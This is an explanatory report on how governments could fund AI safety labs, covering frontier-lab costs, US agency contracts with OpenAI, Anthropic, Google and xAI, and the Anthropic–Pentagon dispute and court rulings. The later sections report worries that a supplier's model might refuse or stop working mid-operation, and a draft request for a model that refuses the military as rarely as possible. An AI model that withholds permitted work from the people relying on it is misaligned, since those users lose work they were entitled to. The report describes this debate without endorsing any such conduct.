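# Government contracts, prizes and advance commitments as income for AI safety labs

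## What income can a lab have besides product sales, and how much does frontier work cost?

An AI safety lab is an organisation whose stated first purpose is to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Some safety labs study models that other developers have built, while others train their own. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, is also a frontier lab, meaning that its models are among the most capable in existence. Work at that level takes huge amounts of compute, the chips and running time needed to train and operate AI models. Anthropic pays for its compute largely by selling access to Claude. The reasoning is that studying the most capable models requires having one, which takes a great deal of money. Critics of commercial labs fear that sales end up determining what a lab works on and how fast. Elon Musk made that charge in court against OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, in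 February 2024, accusing it of putting profit ahead of the public good. Musk, who was running a competing lab at the time, dropped the suit that June, according to Contrary Research. The concern doesn't depend on his case, however, and governments could in principle pay for the work instead.

Anthropic usually books its compute a year to a year and a half before using it, which leaves the company little room to cut costs in the short run (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). Its customers can leave at any time, and this mismatch puts pressure on its finances (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the company held contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September 2026 and owed $69.8 billion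 under its compute and infrastructure commitments over the following twelve months. New sales or the company's cash will have to fill most of that gap, and the cash would last a little under two years at that rate.

Safety decisions can then cost a lab revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Enforcing those rules means turning some of that money away. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has let sales overrule safety, and the company has legal protections against doing so. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust of people with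 no financial stake elects most of its directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that the company was playing down to investors both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he was right, addressing investors had already changed what the company was prepared to say.

### The ways a government can pay

Non-product revenue is income from sources other than selling a standard product or service to the general market. Economists divide public money for innovation into push funding, which pays for effort in advance, and pull funding, which pays for results once they are delivered. The table applies this distinction to the main funding mechanisms.

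| Mechanism | How it works | Push or pull | Who bears the risk of failure | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | The government specifies research and pays a lab to do it | Push | The payer, if the contract repays costs; the lab, if the price is fixed | Research it chose |
| Grant | The government supports research that the lab proposed | Push | The payer | Research, usually public, with little control over it |
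| Anchor purchase | A large, early, predictable order lets the supplier raise other money and build | Mostly pull, often with some payment in advance | Both | A product or service shaped to its needs |
| Inducement prize | The government promises a sum to whoever first or best meets a stated goal | Pull | The competitors | A result, though often no rights in it |
| Advance market commitment | The government binds itself to buy or subsidise a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a specification | Pull | The lab, until the product meets the specification | A product on agreed terms |
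| Compute in kind | The government lets the lab use public computers free or cheaply | Push | The payer | Research, and a say in which projects run |
| Sovereign deal | A state or its investment fund offers a package of capital, energy, data centres or purchases | Either | Varies with the terms | Influence, local capacity or early access |

Timing matters more for an AI lab than for most recipients of public money, because the lab must pay for compute long before it has a result. A lab that hopes to win a prize must find someone to pay for the chips in the meantime, and if that is an investor, the lab again faces commercial expectations. Push funding avoids this problem because it pays up front, but it gives an official a reason to ask every quarter what the lab is doing. With pull funding, the official only has to define success, which is easy enough for a vaccine dose but much harder for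 a model that will not deceive its operators.

Much of what governments pay AI companies does not belong in the table. A ministry that buys Claude subscriptions for its staff is buying a product, as the consulting firm Deloitte did when it made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and it has a customer's interest in price, reliability and new features. The test is whether the money pays for work that the lab would not otherwise do. A contract to find out whether models hide their objectives from their testers meets this test, but a bulk order of the ordinary service does not, whatever its size or the agency that signs it. Adapting a model to run on a classified network is a borderline case, because the engineering is custom work but the government ends up with model access, and the work may teach nobody anything about safety. Anthropic's sales to public bodies need to be sorted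 by this test, contract by contract.

Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, because it buys a share of the company. The return on that share has to come from future sales, so investment postpones commercial pressure and may well increase it. The sums are large enough to confuse any comparison with government spending. OpenAI raised $120 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second, according to *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026). Some of Anthropic's investment has been state money. The Singaporean fund GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX were among the leaders of its $30 billion round in February, but they were buying shares like any other investor, so their money wasn't revenue either.

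Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz put the total raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand, while Sacra counts about $125 billion raised. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. So customers now cover nearly all of the lab's costs, and a government would have to replace that revenue.

### What Anthropic spends

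Anthropic published its accounts for the first time on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended filing that revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion and the operating loss was $567 million. Operating costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year at that rate. The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but nearly all of it is an accounting charge that doesn't reflect what the work costs. Anthropic has issued notes that will convert into shares, and the value of those notes rose with the company's own.

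Even the operating figure is too high, because it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, the yearly rate falls to about $62 billion. The figure also includes $5 billion of compute that Anthropic bought under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. A publicly funded lab might also have to buy compute on such terms if its government approves budgets one year at a time.

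The accounts don't show how much of the rest goes on research. Their line for compute and infrastructure, $9.86 billion in the third quarter, covers both training new models and serving customers. There are two ways to estimate the research share.

R&D World charts the research and development expense at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, or 57% of operating costs of about $17 billion. If research and development made up the same share of the third quarter's costs, it would come to $35 billion to $40 billion a year, depending on whether the donation charge is included. At the first half's pace, it would be just under $20 billion a year.

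The other estimate starts from compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, a split of 60 to 40. It calls these estimates somewhat speculative. If the split still held in the third quarter of 2026, compute for research was costing about $24 billion a year, excluding researchers' pay. The research share may have fallen, since serving a customer base that grew this fast takes a lot of chips.

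The two methods' estimates overlap at around $30 billion, a reasonable round figure for a frontier lab's research costs in late 2026. This is probably a little high for a lab without products, because companies usually count some product engineering as research.

The figure will also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion, as Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates. The contracts that Anthropic has signed for future years point the same way, although published totals for them differ by a factor of two, mostly because they count different things:

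- The $417 billion in Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, covers future leases of compute and infrastructure, and leaves out purchases of cloud services.
- The "roughly $800b" in Mowshowitz's account is for compute commitments in general. Anthropic had left the overall total blank in its October filing, so this was an outsider's figure.
- The $895.4 billion in the November amendment is Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases together, including some that it signed after the end of September.

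The last figure, $895.4 billion in commitments, is the one to use, with some care. About $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions such as a partner's financing or a regulator's approval, or comes with a right to terminate, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the total. The $895 billion is spread over many years, with half falling before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The half before 2031 averages about $105 billion a year, for research and customers combined, compared with the roughly $40 billion that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter. A government that matched the 2026 research budget and then held it flat would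 soon be paying too little to keep a lab at the frontier.

### Three levels of ambition

A full frontier lab without products would cost about $30 billion a year at late-2026 prices, with a plausible range of $20 billion to $40 billion. Very little of that would go to safety research in the narrow sense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated safety work took about 6% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The estimate covers only one week and uses the company's own definition of safety work. Six percent of $24 billion is about $1.4 billion, so a government paying for the whole lab would mostly be paying for the models that the safety researchers work on. That may still be a good bargain if the government values being among the leading developers more than it values the safety research.

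A **follower lab**, which trains models some months behind the best, costs far less. The nearest public evidence comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first six, or about $420 million and $620 million a year. Dropping their products would have saved little, since running models for customers accounted for only 12% of MiniMax's spending and 3% of Z.ai's. If costs at this level have risen three- or fourfold since 2025, as they have at the frontier, a lab in the same position would now need $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion a year, and $2 billion is a reasonable working estimate.

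Part of the saving may come from learning from the leaders, which should in theory reduce the number of experiments a company needs to run itself. When Epoch AI checked company accounts, MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not. A follower lab could run experiments on how training shapes a model's behaviour, which outsiders cannot do on someone else's model. However, it would encounter any danger that appears only in the most capable systems some months after the frontier labs did.

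A **research group** that studies other developers' models spends most of its money on salaries. Assuming each person costs $400,000 a year including overheads, a hundred people cost $40 million. Access to models adds relatively little. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of biological databases in which about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, the fragments of text developers count to measure usage. At $50 per million tokens, the price Sacra lists for output from Claude Fable 5.1, the run would have cost about $10,500. Including some rented chips for modifying and retraining openly available models, $50 million a year is a realistic budget and $100 million a generous one. For comparison, Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million.

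A research group on a $50 million government budget can query a commercial model through the same interface as any customer, but the developer keeps the weights, the training data and the unreleased versions. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic made this offer voluntarily and on its own terms. To get inside access, the research group would need either more such offers or a law that required developers to make them.

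## How much have US agencies paid frontier AI developers since 2024?

US agencies have paid frontier developers far less than the $30 billion a year that a frontier lab without products would need. In the best-known deals, four agreements from 2025 with ceilings totaling $800 million, the Pentagon committed only about $8 million at signing. The true total must be higher, because agencies often buy AI through other contractors and keep some orders secret. The best clue to its size is Anthropic's March 2026 forecast of more than $500 million a year from public-sector customers. That was under 3% of the company's revenue at the time, and by the third quarter its revenue had more than tripled.

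### Through contractors into classified systems

Anthropic's models first reached classified systems inside other companies' products. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, dates this to 2024 and cites a partnership that November with the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In such arrangements, the agency pays the contractor for a complete system, and the contractor pays Anthropic for the model inside it. Federal purchasing records list the contractor, and the lab's share usually stays private.

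Intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since then, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the same case. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, still through partners' platforms. Anthropic spent money on this market long before it contracted directly with the Pentagon. It had to build infrastructure, get the government's security authorisation for cloud services and go through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret facility clearance.

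One piece of this early work was close to safety research. In 2024, Anthropic and the Department of Energy evaluated a model in a top-secret environment, which no frontier lab had done before. In its complaint, Anthropic describes the evaluation as a collaboration and mentions no fee.

OpenAI was also gaining federal customers. By June 2025 they included the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Treasury, according to OpenAI (2025). The company was then combining its government work under one name.

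### A $200 million ceiling and a $2 million obligation

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed nearly identical agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each had a $200 million ceiling. CDAO (2025) described their purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps rather than answering one question.

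All four were other transaction agreements, which are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rule book for ordinary federal purchases. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, the two sides negotiate terms from scratch to suit the project. This appeals to companies that don't want to set up a special accounting system for one customer, but it gives the government less information about what the work costs.

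The Pentagon can use such an agreement for a prototype only if the project meets one of four conditions. The simplest is to include a company that doesn't usually work for the military, and OpenAI's agreement met that condition. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may order production from the same company without a new competition, as long as companies competed for the original agreement. The chance of larger orders is probably worth more to a lab than the prototype money.

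The Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototypes and about $2 billion to production through these agreements in the 2024 fiscal year. GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't track the ordinary contracts that follow from prototypes, so it can't tell how many prototypes lead to orders.

A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under an agreement. An obligation is money that it has legally committed to pay, which it pays out as the company delivers. Obligations can be far below the ceiling. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then scaled the programme back after technical problems. In the four fiscal years to 2024, the Pentagon obligated $1.7 billion to Microsoft under all the company's other-transaction agreements combined.

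OpenAI's agreement has the same gap on a smaller scale. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) valued the agreement at $200,000,000 and obligated $1,999,998, according to *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The agreement was for a fixed amount, so OpenAI would have to pay any extra cost of building the prototypes. The obligated money would pay about five researchers for a year at $400,000 each.

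HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records, puts total obligations under OpenAI's agreement at $2.0 million in an entry last modified on 31 March 2026, more than nine months after signing. The defence news site Breaking Defense had expected the rest of the money to follow quickly. Its article *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted the deal's planned completion date of July 2026 with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread a large headline figure over many years and guarantee little of it. Since signing, the Pentagon has extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the potential value from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999.

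The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gives identical figures for the other three labs, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the last of which apparently contracted through a company called AIQ Phase. The initial sums for all four labs total $7,999,992, or 1% of the combined $800 million ceiling. Anthropic's entry on HigherGov, which the government last modified in August 2025, still showed the initial sum. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* notes that the $800 million depends on the Pentagon exercising every option, "which isn't guaranteed".

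These records could miss a good deal:

- Classified orders don't normally appear in public purchasing data.
- Sales through Palantir, a cloud provider or a reseller appear under that company's name.
- A follow-on contract may have its own number and no visible link to the prototype.
- The Pentagon may have added money after the last update.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to extend their work to classified networks, a much bigger job than the first prototypes. But the March record of the amended agreement shows an increase of only one dollar. Either the classified work brought in almost no new money at first, or the Pentagon is paying for it under an order that the public can't see.

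### What the labs had to deliver

The news site The Intercept sued for the contract documents and in September 2026 reported on more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted. According to its article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. OpenAI had announced its agreement in milder terms, citing examples such as health care for service members, procurement data and cyber defence.

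The agreements also required the labs to brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy staff would join tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a scenario such as a crisis or an attack. Google was to run seminars on responsible AI and report on how adversaries use the technology. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment added company engineers who would work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands and in theatres of operation. Later versions of the agreements contain further deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

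Risk forecasting was the item closest to safety research. The labs would predict the dangers of their next models so that the Pentagon could prepare for them and "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She also thought the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favoured risks that suited the companies. Her objection has force because the labs also hope to sell the Pentagon their next models. But an independent forecaster would need access to unreleased models, which the labs don't have to give.

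A forecast of this kind mostly repeats what a lab has already learned from testing its models. The agreements pay for some work that the labs wouldn't otherwise do, but most of that work adapts models to military needs. The military could also influence the labs by supplying test data and briefings on its missions and threats, which the companies could use in developing and releasing their technology. The stated aim was to refine frontier models for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Two documents, which the Pentagon and OpenAI both call drafts released by mistake, went further and included a request for a model that would refuse the military as rarely as possible.

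### From a dollar a user to a price per token

Outside the Pentagon, the labs began by charging almost nothing for their products. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the whole federal government, and its OneGov programme negotiates one price for every agency. In August 2025, GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). The price was $1 per user, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). Google charged even less, at 47 cents per agency for a year of Gemini.

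GSA says its AI agreements have widened access to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. If all of them had taken a Claude account, Anthropic would have received $3.5 million. GSA also credits the agreements with saving the government about $1.4 billion. That figure gives some idea of the size of the discount, but it isn't revenue the companies lost, since agencies would surely have bought less at full price. The labs used the offers to win customers. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

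Federal agencies are losing their free and nearly free access to AI. In September 2026 they had to start paying for USAi, the government's own AI platform (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). That month OpenAI replaced its flat fee with a charge based on use. Agencies get 50% off tokens for 27 months from 1 October, and state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic's $1 offer, which GSA had broken off during the company's dispute with the Pentagon and later resumed, ran until the end of October. A 40% discount on tokens replaced it (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google's 47-cent deal lasted longer, expiring on 15 November, and the company extended its agreement again (Will, 2026, *Google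 again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

Under the new terms, a lab earns more as agencies use its models more, but the agencies don't commit to buying anything. The OpenAI agreement has no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment, according to GSA, and Anthropic's has no minimum purchase. The labs have guaranteed a discount to buyers who can stop at any time, so these agreements aren't anchor purchases. The discounted price also has to cover the cost of running the models, so only part of the revenue could go to research.

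### Classified networks, with no prices attached

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced its widest set of AI agreements so far. Eight companies would deploy their technology on its secret and most highly classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection (a start-up that NVIDIA backs). Several mainly supply chips and cloud services rather than frontier models. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

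In its announcement, the Pentagon didn't specify how much it was paying the companies, "if anything", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), which also reports that some already had contracts while others were still settling the details. According to the official release, the companies are providing "resources to deploy their capabilities", which could mean that they bear some of the cost. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts' breadth or substance, despite earlier requests (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full terms by 20 July.

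Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said it wanted so many suppliers because relying on any one partner would be irresponsible. Using many suppliers is sensible for a military buyer, but it leaves each lab with a smaller and less certain share of the work. It also makes a lab easier to replace if it objects to how the Pentagon uses its models.

### Where the federal AI billions go

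Some published figures for federal AI spending are much larger. The most prominent come from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, up from $675 million in the previous count. The potential value had risen from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, about 99% of it at the Department of Defense.

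Total obligations rose about elevenfold between the two counts, partly because the earlier count covered about 20 months and the new one about 30. Obligations per month rose about sevenfold, from roughly $34 million to $240 million. Agencies had obligated only 8% of the contracts' $91.8 billion potential value. Most of that value is in contracts that set a price for each order as it comes, so it is a better guide to how much agencies could buy than to how much they will.

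Denford and his colleagues also used a crude method, including any contract whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Such a search picks up contracts in which AI is a small part of the work and misses AI purchases described in other words.

Some of the published figures can't be right:

- The 2024 data set has 489 contracts in total, yet the Department of Defense alone supposedly had 657.
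- The department's potential contract value rose from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, an increase of about 2,000%, but the published figure is 1,605%.
- The two industry categories that supposedly make up 98% of spending add up to $383 million in obligations on new contracts, about a twentieth of the $7.2 billion.

The last mismatch may come from figures carried over from the previous edition, since the same two categories' potential value of $4.1 billion is close to the 2024 total. The headline totals are probably sound because they agree with their stated growth rates, but the breakdowns are much less reliable.

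Very little of this money goes directly to frontier developers. A keyword search should have found the OpenAI and Anthropic prototype agreements, because their public descriptions both contain the word "AI". Even if the count includes all four agreements, their $8 million is about 0.1 per cent of the $7.2 billion. Large, established vendors now dominate the total. Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture's federal business were already prominent in the 2024 edition. Some of these vendors pass money on to the labs whose models they use, and the labs' own accounts are a better source for how much.

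### The government's share of a lab's revenue

In March 2026, Anthropic executives told the court what a government ban would cost. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Existing and expected Pentagon contracts accounted for more than $150 million a year. That is about 5% of the $2.9 billion a year in the Brookings count. It is also far more than the prototype agreement's $2 million, so most of the expected Pentagon income must have been coming through other channels or not yet have arrived.

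These are forecasts, and an executive trying to show irreparable harm has a reason to make them high. Recurring revenue is a yearly rate based on current or expected business, not money already received. "Public sector" may also include state or foreign governments as well as US agencies. However, public-sector recurring revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic projected it would reach several billion dollars within five years.

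Anthropic's other business grew even faster. Its run-rate revenue, or recent revenue scaled to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. If it grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it would have been about $19 billion in early March, when Anthropic went to court. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

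| Date | Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate | $500 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 5.6% |
| Early March 2026 (estimate) | $19 billion | 2.6% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 1.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.7% |

The last two rows assume that public-sector sales stayed at the level of the March forecast. To keep their March share, those sales would have had to reach about $1.8 billion a year by the third quarter. OpenAI was in a similar position when it signed with the Pentagon. Breaking Defense calculated that the contract's full $200 million ceiling was 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. The amount obligated was 0.02% of that revenue.

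Nearly all of the half a billion dollars appears to be payment for using Claude, and Anthropic has to spend part of it on the chips that run Claude for those customers. If the full amount were research funding, it would pay for about six days of research at a frontier lab, a quarter of a follower lab's yearly budget, or five to ten research groups that study other developers' models.

The government affects far more of Anthropic's revenue than it pays directly, because defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon also buy Claude. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that the ban could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", several times what it expected to earn from the whole public sector.

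## What happens when a lab refuses its government customer's terms?

The ban that Krishna Rao was describing followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for anything lawful. When Anthropic did not agree, the Trump administration labelled the company a risk to national security and told the whole government to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts and has so far won in one and lost in the other.

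### Two exceptions and a deadline

Anthropic's terms for military users had always contained both restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms were otherwise looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

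In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider rollout on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would have done little to resolve its concern. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

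Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He added that the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from every agency and from anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to take Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

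Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department and others had stopped using Claude or begun to do so. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders, although the department had worked with Anthropic on the top-secret model evaluation in 2024.

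None of these agencies had been involved in the dispute, and Anthropic said that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Working for a dozen agencies instead of one may not protect a lab, because a president can order all of them to drop it at once.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two different laws. These laws also determined which court would hear each challenge, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

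| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 supply chain security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or other subversion | Similar acts, plus extracting data from a product or manipulating it |
| Where it applies | The Pentagon's national security systems | Procurement across the federal government |
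| Who heard the challenge | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld it 2-1 on 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation while the case went on. The D.C. Circuit declined to do the same for the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the fact that they would have had to manage how the military obtains AI in the middle of a war. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported in April that Anthropic could therefore sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon, and that defence contractors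 could use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. To prove First Amendment retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found the motive in the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The Pentagon's whole written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

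The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin didn't believe it. The restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no hearing before the designation, and that openly stating a contract term did not make the company a saboteur.

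A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The two judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They reasoned that because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and the Pentagon can't stay on an old version for ever, each new version could bring limits that the Pentagon had not agreed to.

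Anthropic also lost on procedure. The court held that any failure to warn the company was harmless, because Anthropic later put its case to Hegseth, who rejected it in June. On the speech claim, the majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. The courts conflict most sharply on this point, because both considered Michael's memo. Their views of the law are easier to reconcile, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

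Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" in the 2018 law means something deceptive, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had written its restrictions into a contract that the Pentagon could read. Henderson also reasoned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) sides with her and faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

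On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer had already said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

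### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The government's argument begins with democratic accountability. Voters choose a president, Congress makes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. A supplier with its own list of forbidden uses adds a check that nobody elected. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, wrote the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, according to AFPI, but he thinks it can't reasonably expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

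The other half of the argument is about reliability. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. He also said that Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception to its limits, which would be useless to a commander under fire. Katsas called the prospect of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail "deeply sobering" (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). This worry applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith, since a lab that is sincere about safety is, if anything, more likely to withdraw its model.

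Anthropic responds that a seller may set terms and a buyer may buy elsewhere. The company said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. A week later, Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that operational decisions belong to the military and that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Before the ban, he had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but she objected to punishing Anthropic across the economy for publicly explaining its refusal.

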